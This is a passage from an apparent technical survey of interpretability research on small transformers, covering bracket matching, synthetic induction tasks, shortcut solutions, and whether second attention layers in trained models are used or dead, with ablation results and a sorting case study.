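Wen and colleagues call the general requirement the balance condition. A matched pair does not affect which brackets may come next, so its two brackets must together add nothing to the second layer's attention output. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model whose first layer outputs only type and depth must meet this condition to predict perfectly at every length. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would accumulate, and after layer normalization they would overwhelm the information about the brackets still open. With a suitable first layer and a large enough second MLP, the condition is also sufficient.

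The condition constrains the attention map only loosely. The ratio between the weight on an opening bracket and the weight on its closing partner must be the same from every closing bracket at which the model makes a prediction. The weight on each pair is otherwise free, so many different maps satisfy the condition, including a perfectly even one. Wen and colleagues checked this by training models with attention fixed to be even, which scored over 99%.

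The counts alone couldn't produce that score. Without position information, the counts and the last bracket determine the answer unless the last bracket is a closing one and both types are still open. In long random strings from this language, this happens before about 16% of closing brackets. Guessing the more common open type is then right 60% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of about 94%, or nearer 95% for strings as short as these. The even-attention models must therefore have been using their second attention sublayer even though its attention map has no structure, so a featureless map is not evidence of a dead layer.

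The same calculation shows that a model with a dead second attention sublayer could come within about two points of the 97% that Wen and colleagues' models reached.

Models with high accuracy at the training lengths were far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and accuracy was lower in models that departed further from the balance condition. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training if adding a balanced string before the input changed their output. This brought the models closer to the balance condition and improved their accuracy on long strings.

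### Unused heads with normal weights

Weights can also make an unused component look used. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines a two-layer model with four heads per layer, trained on strings with three types of bracket. At every position, the model outputs the current token's type, the depth, and whether the string has already broken a rule, rather than predicting the next bracket.

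McCann used mean ablation to measure how much each head contributed. For two of the four heads in the second layer, the loss rose by less than 0.0001. For the first-layer head that counts depth, it rose by 23. Yet the two unused heads had weight norms comparable to those of the active heads. (The norm here measures the overall size of the matrices that turn a head's input into what it adds to the stream.)

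The second layer as a whole was not dead, because another of its heads averages the error signals from earlier positions, as the second layer does in the two-layer Dyck-1 recognizer. The evidence is also limited, since McCann trained ten seeds but reports the unused heads for only one. McCann also writes that this model uses all eight heads to varying degrees, which is hard to reconcile with calling two of them unused, unless their remaining effect is negligible.

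An unused head can still have normal norms. Once a head stops affecting the loss, only weight decay changes its weights, shrinking them slightly at each training step. At McCann's settings, weight decay would shrink them by only about 1% over a full run of 60,000 steps.

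## Synthetic induction: how the training data can let one layer suffice

In an induction task, a model predicts the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Like bracket matching, this generally takes a second attention sublayer. But researchers usually train small models on randomly generated sequences, and some generators produce sequences so regular that one layer can predict them without finding the previous occurrence. A two-layer model trained on such sequences could have a dead second layer even though its task is called induction.

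### The two-layer circuit

The usual induction circuit has one attention head in each of two layers. The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, writes the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream at each position. Its queries and keys use only position, so it works for any tokens. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence, the stream at B's position then holds both identities in separate directions. When A appears again at the end, the second-layer head can attend to the position where A is stored as the previous token and copy B from it.

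Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the matching head an induction head. They define it as a head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. Such heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. When the researchers removed induction heads from small language models, the models benefited much less from more preceding text, so these models do use the layers that contain those heads.

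The two heads can't share a layer because one uses the other's output. In the first layer, the key at B depends only on B and its position, so the attention score from the final A to B is the same whichever token came before B.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*) found this division of labor in two-layer models with one head per layer and no MLPs. They trained the models on 64-token sequences over an alphabet of 64 tokens, some more common than others. Each sequence contained a random segment twice, at random places in random filler. Around step 2,000, the models suddenly began to copy the second segment correctly. At the same time, the directions in which the first-layer head wrote its output came to match those the second-layer head used to compare tokens. A one-layer model trained on the same data learned only which tokens were common.

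### What the one-layer bound covers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the general task only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors, p is the number of bits of precision and n is the number of tokens in the sequence. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows like the logarithm of n, as long as the alphabet has no more than n tokens.

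Their proof is another communication argument. Alice holds a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and can send only one message. She has to send at least k bits, because with a shorter message two different lists would look the same to Bob.

An induction sequence can encode this problem. Alice writes her bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions, with a question mark just before the bit he wants, another at the end, and zeros elsewhere. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`. The token after the first question mark is 0, the bit Bob wants.

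Suppose a one-layer transformer could always make this prediction. As in the bracket arguments, Alice can send her share of the attention sums in hmp bits, up to a constant factor, and Bob can finish the computation and read off his bit. The message must therefore contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits. An MLP after the attention doesn't help, since Bob can compute that too.

Like the bounds for brackets, this one is weak for short sequences. For one head with 16 numbers of 32 bits each, it rules nothing out for sequences shorter than 1,000 tokens, so it can't explain why Song and colleagues' one-layer model failed at length 64. That model had no MLP, which limits what the readout can extract from the attention output. Training may also have missed a solution that exists.

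The argument depends on Bob being free to ask for any bit. If the earlier occurrence can be in only D places in the dataset, Alice needs to send only D bits. If the place never changes, one bit is enough, however long the sequence is. Yang and colleagues note that the induction task has several variants with slightly different solutions, and the theorem doesn't apply to all the datasets called induction.

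### Copying from a fixed distance

The simplest way to fix the distance to the token that must be copied is to repeat a block of fixed length p. The next token is then always the same as the one p − 1 places before the current token. In `QWERTYQW`, p is 6 and the current token is the W in position 8. The correct prediction is E, which is five places back, in position 3.

One attention head can do this using only position information. If the head gives the position five places back a score 8 higher than any other, that position gets e⁸, or about 2,981, times as much attention as each other position. At position 23, the 22 other positions together get less than 1% of the attention. The head copies the right token without comparing any tokens, but it fails when the block length changes. In `QWERTYUQW`, for example, the token five places back is R, but the correct prediction is still E.

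*Phase Space Attention* (2026) measures how often copying from a fixed distance predicts the right token. When the second half of a sequence repeats the first exactly, this rule predicts every repeated token correctly. After the researchers randomized the repeat length, the best fixed distance was right only 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random guessing.

Positional rules can still work when the distance varies. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice and the model must copy the token that followed the first trigger (the answer). The same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, comes before the first trigger and between the answer and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the triggers are in positions 4 and 9 and the answer is in position 5. For any ℓ, the answer is in position (p + 1)/2, where p is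 the second trigger's position, so a positional rule fits all the training data.

The positional rule becomes harder to learn as ℓ varies more, because the model has to learn a separate link for each length (9 to 5, 11 to 6 and so on), while every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same matching rule. Kawata and colleagues summarize this with a ratio: they divide the probability of each ℓ by ℓ, then divide the largest of these values by their sum. The ratio is 1 if ℓ is always 3, about 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, and about 0.21 if the range is 8 to 13.

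They analyzed a simplified one-layer model whose input already included the previous token, and took one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. They proved that this model learns to match the trigger when the ratio is low and to use position when the ratio is high. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens.

Three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same trend, though the change was less sharp. With little variety in ℓ, the models often answered with the token at the midpoint, even when the researchers had moved the first trigger. This is good evidence that deeper models also learn positional shortcuts, but it doesn't show how many layers those models used.

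### Pairs that recur across sequences

A model can also learn which tokens tend to follow each other across the dataset. One layer can combine these statistics with information from the current sequence by using a skip-trigram, a rule that predicts the next token from the current token and an earlier one, regardless of the tokens between them.

Suppose that either B or C follows A in every training sequence, with equal probability, and that the choice stays the same throughout a sequence. A single head can learn to attend from A to any earlier B or C and copy it. This prediction is correct when only one of the two appears in the sequence. If both appear in a fifth of the sequences, the head is right half the time in those, so its overall accuracy is 80% + 10% = 90%, compared with 50% for a model that uses only the current token. An induction circuit would get 100%, so the second layer can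 add only 10 percentage points.

The head never checks what came before B. If the generator instead chose A's successor at random for each sequence, the same strategy would do no better than picking a token from the context at random. With 30 different tokens, it would be right about 3% of the time.

Song and colleagues tested something similar on a larger scale by drawing the repeated segments from a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments in the pool, their two-layer models failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, the models memorized the segments instead and still had low error on the training distribution. A model that has memorized a segment can continue it from the last few tokens without finding the earlier copy, and one attention sublayer can collect those tokens. The memorizing models had very different attention patterns from the others, but an ablation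 would be needed to show whether their second layers were dead.

### Ruling out recent tokens

A model can also lower its loss without finding the answer if the answer is unlikely to be a token it has just seen. Suppose the alphabet has six letters and each block repeats a random ordering of all six. The next letter in the repeated part is then never one of the last five.

Guessing among six letters gives 17% accuracy and a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. A head that attends evenly to the current letter and the two before it, and lowers the scores of the letters it finds, leaves three candidates. Accuracy rises to 33%, and the loss falls to ln 3, or 1.10. If the head attends to the last five letters, only one candidate remains. After `QWERTYQW`, the last five letters are R, T, Y, Q and W, so the answer must be E. This also helps in the first block, where an induction head has nothing to copy, because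 only Y remains after `QWERT`.

With a larger alphabet, exclusion alone achieves little, but it can still help a model that also copies from the context. If a block has six different letters, ruling out the last three cuts the candidates from six to three, whatever the size of the alphabet.

### Four repeats of a six-letter block

One small experiment made both positional copying and exclusion possible. Each 24-letter sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times. The experimenter trained attention-only models with four heads per layer, then worked out what they did from their weights and attention patterns.

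The plain one-layer model copied from roughly the last ten letters, favoring the nearest, and avoided repeating the current letter. Another one-layer model had "smeared" keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's and so allow matching in one layer, but it didn't need to match anything. Two of its heads copied the letter five places back, as in the fixed-distance shortcut, and the other two suppressed the last few letters. The two-layer model seemed to suppress the last four to six letters and copy the earliest appearance of the next one, with its second layer using a position shift from the first. The experimenter had little confidence in this description of the two-layer model.

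The table gives the losses of the smeared-key and two-layer models. For the last two rows, the experimenter joined two different blocks, as in `XYZRSTABCDEF`, and measured the loss on the next 12 letters, which repeated one of the blocks twice.

| Test sequences | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Doubled letters, such as `AABBCC` | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two blocks, then the first block twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
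| Two blocks, then the second block twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The models are much closer on ordinary sequences than on the last row. Both did worse on the doubled letters because they had learned to avoid repeating a letter, which is usually correct with 26 letters.

The two-layer model's loss of 6.42 is worse than the 3.26 it would get by guessing evenly among 26 letters. An induction head would have done well on either continuation, because nearly every letter in it comes after the same letter it followed earlier. The two-layer model had therefore not learned general induction, even though it seems to have used its second layer.

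Training does not necessarily find the best shortcut. Copying the letter five places back would predict every letter after the first block. If the loss is an average over the 23 letters after the first, a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.71, and both models in the table were well above that. The plain one-layer model spread its attention widely when it could have focused on one position. The strong weight decay used in training may have kept the attention scores too small for a sharp focus.

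### Blocks of unknown length

A 2026 experiment varied the block length from 16 to 48 tokens and used an alphabet of 256. It compared a one-layer model with two heads side by side, a two-layer model, and a "sequential" model in which the second head could read the first head's output within a single layer.

The side-by-side model's loss fell from about 5.7 to 2.8 and then stopped improving. The model attended to a broad band of positions about one block back. This rough use of position helped but didn't identify the next token. Guessing evenly among the block's tokens would give a loss of about 3.4 if all block lengths were equally common. The sequential model formed an induction circuit slightly earlier than the two-layer model, but the two-layer model eventually became more accurate, with a loss close to zero.

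The sequential model has two attention steps in series, which allow the same composition as two layers. Its result therefore mainly shows that induction needs two successive attention steps, though the experimenter presented it as possible evidence for induction in one layer. The MLP between the two steps in a standard transformer isn't essential.

A reader also objected that the sequences are periodic, so a model only has to infer the block length and remember the first block. The experimenter agreed that the data allow this, but replied that attention patterns and ablations can show which method a model uses.

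Attention patterns alone can't distinguish a head that matches tokens from one that has inferred the period. On a periodic sequence, both attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence, which is the block length minus one positions back. The ablations are more informative. Corrupting the input to the keys raised the loss most, as we would expect if the matching head uses the previous-token head's output to find matches. A repeated segment surrounded by random filler would be a clearer test, because it has no period to infer.

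### Trained models with a removable second layer

No published report appears to describe a standard two-layer transformer that was trained on synthetic induction and keeps its accuracy when its second layer is removed. The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues are still the clearest cases of a second attention sublayer that can be removed.

The available studies of two-layer models mostly describe second layers that the model uses. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes several solutions that transformers learn on sequences of random states. In the one that uses pairs of neighboring states, only the first attention sublayer attends to the previous state, and the second attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same arrangement in a model with nine heads per layer,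 where both types of head emerged just as the model solved the task.

The attention map in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* comes from 16-token sequences whose second half repeats the first. In the second half, the second-layer heads attend seven places back, as a purely positional head would. The simultaneous appearance of the previous-token heads is therefore better evidence for composition than the map.

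These studies investigate induction, so their training data generally reward it. They provide little evidence about what happens when a shortcut is available. *Phase Space Attention*, which gives a single layer direct access to the previous token, points out that when two methods both work, accuracy can't show which one a model uses. The same problem would arise if a standard model could use a fixed-distance shortcut.

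The missing experiment, which would be fairly simple, is to train two-layer models from many seeds on blocks of one fixed length, remove each layer in turn, and then do the same with random block lengths. If some of the fixed-length models lost no accuracy without their second layer but failed without their first, they would be the first direct examples of dead layers in synthetic induction.

### Data that close the shortcuts

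A positional rule fails if the distance between the two occurrences varies and nothing else in the sequence reveals it. Varying the block length in a periodic sequence still lets a model infer the period, and the equal gaps in Kawata and colleagues' data still allow the midpoint rule. Song and colleagues' generator avoids both problems by placing the two copies of the segment at random positions.

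If the equal gaps have to stay, longer gaps make matching easier to learn. In Kawata and colleagues' analysis, the distribution that favors matching with the least computation makes the probability of each gap proportional to its length, for gaps up to the number of trigger tokens. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The ratio is then 0.25, compared with 0.48 if the four gaps are equally likely. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it, since the midpoint rule still fits every sequence.

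Memorizing token pairs from other sequences doesn't help the model if each sequence has its own associations. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a generator that draws a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence, with each row chosen uniformly from all possible distributions. The model then has to learn from the sequence itself what tends to follow the current token. One layer can still improve its predictions somewhat by counting how often each token appears in the sequence, because common tokens are more likely to come next.

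Exclusion helps less when blocks are long. Ruling out the last five tokens lowers the loss by 1.79 when there are six candidates, because only one remains, but by only 0.11 when there are 48. If the training data also includes short distances, the answer is sometimes a recent token, so a model that always suppresses recent tokens makes mistakes.

Repetition within a sequence also affects which method a model learns. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares training sets that differ in how often short runs of tokens recur. All the models saw copied segments of up to 20 tokens in training. Those trained on less repetitive data did better on segments of up to 50 tokens, but worse on more repetitive data. We would expect this from matching by content, which doesn't depend on segment length but can find the wrong match when the same run appears twice.

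Researchers can check for shortcuts before training by scoring simple rules on the data, as *Phase Space Attention* does for fixed distances:

| Shortcut | Change to the generator | Rule to score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Vary the distance at random and add random filler | Copy from the best single distance |
| Recurring pairs | Choose each token's successors anew for every sequence | Predict from the current token and the set of earlier tokens |
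| Exclusion | Use long blocks and allow short distances | Guess among the context tokens not seen recently |

If one of these rules comes close to perfect accuracy, the second layer has little to add.

Pairs of sequences can test the trained model more directly. `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?` and `? 1 0 0 0 1 ?` contain the same tokens and both end in `?`, but the correct prediction is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Counting tokens or ruling out the last few gives the same prediction for both, so each rule gets at least one wrong. Copying from a fixed distance also fails on at least one, whatever the distance.

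## Tasks that one layer or two layers can solve: which route trained models take

Some tasks have both a one-layer and a two-layer solution, and a two-layer model can score well with either. Researchers have to disable parts of a model to find out which solution it has learned. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this in small transformers and found that some models make little use of one layer, while others use both layers on a task that one could solve.

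### Induction in one layer

The standard induction circuit takes two layers because a key in the first layer carries no information about the preceding token. *Phase Space Attention* changes the attention calculation so that it does. Every layer adds to each key a multiple of its difference from the key before it:

new keyⱼ = keyⱼ + γ(keyⱼ − keyⱼ₋₁)

The researchers choose the number γ before training, and γ = 0 gives ordinary attention. With γ = 1, the new key is twice the current key minus the previous one. Suppose a model learns queries and original keys whose dot product is −8 when their tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, then B's position gets a score of 0 − (−8) = 8, and the earlier A's position gets −16. The head therefore attends to B and copies it within one layer.

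The method also changes the queries in the same way, which the example leaves out, but only the change to the keys makes matching possible. In a test on small models, changing only the keys gave 95% accuracy, changing both gave 81%, and changing only the queries did worse than chance.

The lower bound for one-layer induction doesn't cover this model. Its proof relies on Alice computing her share of the attention sum alone, but here each of her mixed keys also depends on the preceding token, which Bob holds.

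The researchers trained 192 models to see whether they would use the one-layer route when they also had enough layers for the two-layer circuit. The models covered depths from 2 to 16 layers and eight values of γ, with three seeds for each combination. Each sequence of 128 tokens contained a random run of 24 to 48 tokens, placed at random and repeated once. Copying from a fixed distance rarely works on such sequences, so that shortcut can't explain high accuracy.

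With ordinary attention, a linear probe on the stream after the first layer predicted the next token 0.9% of the time, about chance. With γ at 0.5 or more, the probe was right 76% of the time on average. So at these values of γ the answer was often available after one layer, but that alone doesn't show the model used it.

The researchers tested this by setting γ to zero in some layers of the trained models. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over models trained with γ of at least 0.5.

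| Layers in the model | Mixing disabled everywhere | In the first layer only | In the last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 89.5 | 80.5 | 0.0 |

Disabling the mixing in the first layer does almost as much damage as disabling it in every layer, and disabling it in the last layer does almost none. The exception is deep models with strong mixing. With 16 layers and γ = 2.5, disabling it in the first layer causes a loss of 65.6 points, compared with 92.1 for every layer, so other layers must also be using mixed keys.

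This ablation removes a mechanism, not the whole layer. In the two-layer models, the second layer still has its MLP and ordinary attention, and it may well use them. Final accuracy was between 88% and 94%, compared with 76% for the probe. Some of that gap may exist because the probe was a simple linear readout, but the later layers probably improve on the first layer's answer. We would have to delete the second layer to find out whether it is dead.

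It is also odd that the models took this route, because it gave worse results. Models with ordinary attention reached over 99% accuracy at every depth, usually within a few hundred steps, while many of the models with γ of 0.5 or more had not reached 90% after 3,000 steps. However, the mixing may interfere with the two-layer circuit, because it affects every layer and the model can't switch it off.

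Weak mixing allows a fairer comparison between the two routes. At γ = 0.25, the first-layer probe scored about 80% in models with two or four layers, but only at chance in models with seven or more. The deeper models still solved the task, apparently by composing layers in the usual way, although the researchers didn't trace that circuit. With five layers, two of the three seeds learned the one-layer route, and the third did so only with stronger mixing. Depth therefore affected which route the models took, even though the same one-layer mechanism was available to all of them.

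### Two heads, side by side or in sequence

The next task needs no change to attention. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the "Mary and John went to the store" problem to bare names. The model receives two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, and must predict the name that appeared only once. After `John Mary Mary`, the answer is John.

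One layer can do this by arithmetic. If one head copies the first two names and another subtracts the third, the result is John + Mary − Mary = John. A single head can't do both because, without an MLP, it applies the same transformation to a name wherever the name appears.

Adhikari's results fit this account. The models had no MLPs or layer normalization, and their residual stream had eight dimensions. With one head, a one-layer model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was always right. The first head's output pointed roughly toward the sum of the two names, and the second head's pointed roughly toward the correct name minus the wrong one, so adding them cancels the wrong name.

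Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to a different early name depending on which name the sequence repeats. This can only be true of averages over many names. The query at the marker is always the same, and each key depends only on its own name and position, so for any given pair of opening names, the third name can't change how the head divides its attention between them. Making that division depend on the repeated name would require a second layer.

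Adhikari then put one head in each of two layers and got similar accuracy. The additive solution, which doesn't require the heads to compose, was still possible, but the heads composed after training. When Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points. The same subtraction lowered accuracy by about 93 points for the values and 27 for the keys.

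An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing among the six names, so the altered queries must have led the second head to wrong answers as well as removing information it needed. Leading it to wrong answers is an example of spoofing. The size of the drop therefore overstates how much information passed through the queries, but the drop leaves little doubt that the layers composed.

This result is only limited evidence about dead layers, because the model probably needed both of its layers. Each layer had one head, and a one-layer model with one head fails. The result does show that composition can appear even when simple addition would be enough. The comparison isn't exact, because each head in the two-layer model worked with eight numbers instead of four. Two layers with two heads each would be a better test, since the first layer could then solve the task alone.

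The perfect scores also say nothing about generalization. There are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

### Composition on a task that one layer can learn

Models trained on one labeling task used a layer they didn't need. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only models with eight heads per layer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image for the model to label. The query always showed the same character as one of the two earlier images. There were 12,800 characters with 20 images each.

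A model can solve this task by induction, finding the image that matches the query and copying the label next to it. It can also memorize which label belongs to which character and copy whichever of the two labels in the sequence fits the query. This second method is a skip-trigram, so it needs only one layer.

The models learned induction first and later replaced it with the skip-trigram. To measure the skip-trigram alone, Singh and colleagues used test sequences in which the correct label appeared beside the wrong image. By the end of training, the two-layer model chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time. A one-layer model trained on the same data learned the skip-trigram just as well.

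If the second layer could do this alone, the first layer should be dead, and one test seems to show that it is. The test uses a method from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). The researchers ran the model normally and saved the second layer's attention weights and values. They then ran it again without the first layer's output, but gave the second layer its saved weights and values. Accuracy barely changed, but this test blocks only the first layer's direct contribution to the answer.

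The result was very different when they let the second layer recompute its values or keys without the first layer's output:

| What the first layer could no longer affect | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 98.7% |
| The output directly | 98.5% |
| The output directly, and the second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| The output directly, and the second layer's values | 59.3% |
| The output directly, and the second layer's keys | 57.5% |

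The right baseline is 62.5%, which the model scored with every attention head in both layers removed. This is above the 50% expected from guessing because the path from embedding to readout had come to encode a little information about the labels. Removing the first layer's effect on the keys or the values therefore left the model no more accurate than it was without attention. Neither layer is dead here, even though a one-layer model can learn the task.

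Singh and colleagues attribute the composition to how training unfolds. During the induction phase, first-layer heads at each label attend to the image just before it, as previous-token heads do. These heads later switch to attending to the label itself, while the second layer stays almost the same. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, each version behaved much as it had before, except at the very start of training. The two methods therefore share a second layer, and the first layer determines which method the model uses.

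They suspect that the first layer ends up converting each label into something like a typical image of its character. The second layer could then compare the query with this typical image, as it used to compare the query with the earlier images. This would explain why the keys depend so heavily on the first layer, but they say the idea is hard to verify directly.

The shared layer also helps induction develop. On data where only induction works, the models got stuck and learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them a fixed second layer from a model that had finished training on the ordinary data. That layer might have helped only because it had once been part of an induction circuit, so the researchers also tried second layers from a model trained on data where only the skip-trigram works. Only layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences helped.

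This is good evidence that the two methods can share a second layer, but weaker evidence that the final model needs both layers because of that sharing. Repeating the key and value ablations on models that never learned induction would help settle this. If those models also composed their layers for the skip-trigram, the induction phase couldn't be the whole explanation.

A small change to the data also changed which method lasted. In the original data, the query and the matching image were usually different drawings of the same character. When they were identical, induction became easier, and the models kept using this two-layer method even though the one-layer skip-trigram was still possible.

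### When a shortcut slows induction

Learning an easier method first can hinder the two-layer circuit. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer model that could either use induction or memorize common pairs of tokens. Memorization needed no attention, because the readout could map the current token directly to the one it was usually paired with. The model memorized the pairs first, and the sequences it could already predict then provided almost no gradient for learning induction.

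They derive how much gradient the induction circuit still gets once memorization is complete. Let r be the share of queries that involve rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and let v be the share of common tokens whose partner in the sequence isn't the usual one. If the vocabulary is large, the circuit gets a fraction r + (1 − r)v of the gradient it would get without memorization. With r = 20% and v = 10%, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

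Shared parts may explain the difference from the labeling task. The skip-trigram used the same second layer as induction, so learning one could help the model learn the other. The memorized pairs bypass both layers, so they reduce the loss without building anything that induction needs.

### Three layers for a two-layer circuit

Musat and colleagues also trained a model with more layers than its task required. It had three layers with one head each. Each input was four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair. For example, the answer to `AB CD EF GH C` is D. The tokens' embeddings kept changing during training, so the model could not memorize pairs and had to use induction.

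Any two of the three layers can hold the circuit, which leaves one layer over.

| Layers in the circuit | Attends to the previous token | Finds the match | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1 |

The starting weights determined which circuit won. In several thousand runs, the researchers varied the initial strengths of the connections from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3. All other adjustable strengths started at zero. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

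The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when the connection between those layers started out strong. A strong connection between layers 1 and 2 favored the circuit in layers 1 and 3, even though that circuit doesn't use the connection. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both connections to be strong, not just its own.

Musat and colleagues explain this as competition between circuits. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 support each other because both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to do this and competes with both. A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 may therefore suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so that the circuit in layers 1 and 2 becomes dominant. The growth of the connections in their training plots for 12 seeds seems to support this explanation.

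How often each circuit wins depends on the range of starting strengths, so it would mean little as a general statistic. The setup was also very artificial, because training could change only seven numbers, each controlling one step of a possible circuit, and the value matrices were fixed. The circuit with the lowest loss of the three might still do worse than the whole model, so winning doesn't prove that the remaining layer was dead.

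Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models that come closer to showing unused layers. The task has two lookups. The model must find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, then find the token that followed that one. They broke the trained weights into simple components and removed these one by one, always choosing a component whose removal did little harm.

In one model, the five remaining components used only the first three layers. They scored 84.4%, compared with 90.6% for the full model, so the last two layers can't have done much that was essential. In the other model, seven components in the first four layers scored 92.2%, compared with 93.8% for the full model, and the fifth layer was unnecessary.

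The four-layer circuit also shows how an extra layer can become useful during training. Its four main components, in layers 1, 3 and 4 and the readout, are enough for the basic method but scored only 59.4% on their own. The other three components helped the heads avoid irrelevant tokens, and one of them was in layer 2, which the basic method doesn't use.

The labeling models are the strongest evidence here that a two-layer model can use both layers even when one is enough, because a one-layer model trained on the same data did equally well.

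## Sorting numbers: some runs use the second attention layer and some do not

Sorting is the best-controlled case of an unused second attention sublayer. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer model from many seeds and then removed each attention sublayer in turn. Removing the second one left some models sorting perfectly and others unable to sort at all.

The model reads a list of distinct whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and then writes the list from smallest to largest. After `9 4 7 SEP`, it must write 4, then 7, then 9. Each number it writes is added to the input for the next step, so after the first step the task is to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote.

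### One layer can sort

A single attention head can find that number. Qi and Zhong trained one-layer, one-head models without an MLP at a machine-learning bootcamp in 2023 and worked out the rule from the weights. The head gives little attention to numbers that aren't larger than the current one. Among the larger numbers, it gives more attention to smaller ones, and it raises the score of whatever it attends to. Their model sorted all 3,003 sets of ten distinct numbers between 0 and 14.

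Duplicates break this rule because the next number may equal the current one. No one-layer model without position information can sort lists with duplicates. For example, `5 5 5 7 SEP 5` should continue with 5, while `5 5 7 SEP 5 5` should continue with 7. Both sequences end in 5 and contain the same tokens (four 5s, one 7 and one separator), so the model must predict the same next number for both. Gatmiry and colleagues avoid the problem by using distinct numbers.

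*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gave the first sign that sorting needs only one layer, although its own sorting program uses two. The program is written in RASP, a language the paper introduced and Huang and colleagues later adapted to extract programs from bracket models. The first layer counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted list, and the second layer moves it there.

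They then trained transformers of that size, and smaller ones, on sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100. Two layers with one head each got 99.8% of the output right on average, and one layer with one head got 99.0%. One layer with two heads and a wider residual stream got 99.9%. By contrast, accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when the model had one layer fewer.

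Weiss and colleagues suggest that the one-layer models used a form of bucket sort. The models' attention was fairly even, which is enough to count how often each token occurs, and the MLP can then compute which token belongs at each position. In `3 1 1 2`, for example, there are two 1s and one 2, so the third number in the sorted list is 2. These models can handle duplicates because they output the whole sorted list at once and have position information.

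The smaller models were trained from scratch, and nobody removed a layer from a trained two-layer model, so the experiment does not show whether the two-layer models used both layers.

### Two groups of seeds

In Gatmiry and colleagues' main experiment, each list had 16 numbers between 1 and 256. The model had two layers with one head each. It had no position encodings, because longer lists would include positions absent from training. Training ran for 60,000 steps, well past the point of 100% accuracy, until the loss was close to zero. Each step used 4,096 new random lists, so the model could not memorize them. All runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

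Without the second attention sublayer, some models (single-stage) still sorted every list, while the others (two-stage) sorted almost none. Accuracy fell to zero for every seed without the first attention sublayer. In one set of 100 seeds, with numbers up to 128, 74 models were single-stage and 26 were two-stage. These shares depend on the initial weights and on the size of the task and the model.

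The split is so sharp partly because a list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place. A model that independently got each of 16 numbers right 70% of the time would sort only 0.3% of lists correctly. The first layer of a two-stage model can therefore have an accuracy near zero on its own, even though it gets some numbers right very often.

In the single-stage models, the second attention sublayer doesn't seem to be a backup for the first. It can't take over when the first is missing, although that test is slightly unfair because the second then receives unfamiliar input. Stronger evidence is that in the intact models it almost never attends to the number the model predicts.

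The researchers left the second MLP in place, so these models have a dead attention sublayer, but no one has shown that the whole second layer is dead.

### The single-stage solution: choosing among candidates

In a single-stage model, the first attention sublayer usually puts most of its weight on the correct next number and some on slightly larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues use the term "candidate set" for the numbers that get a meaningful share. On average, 3.6 positions each received more than 4% of the attention.

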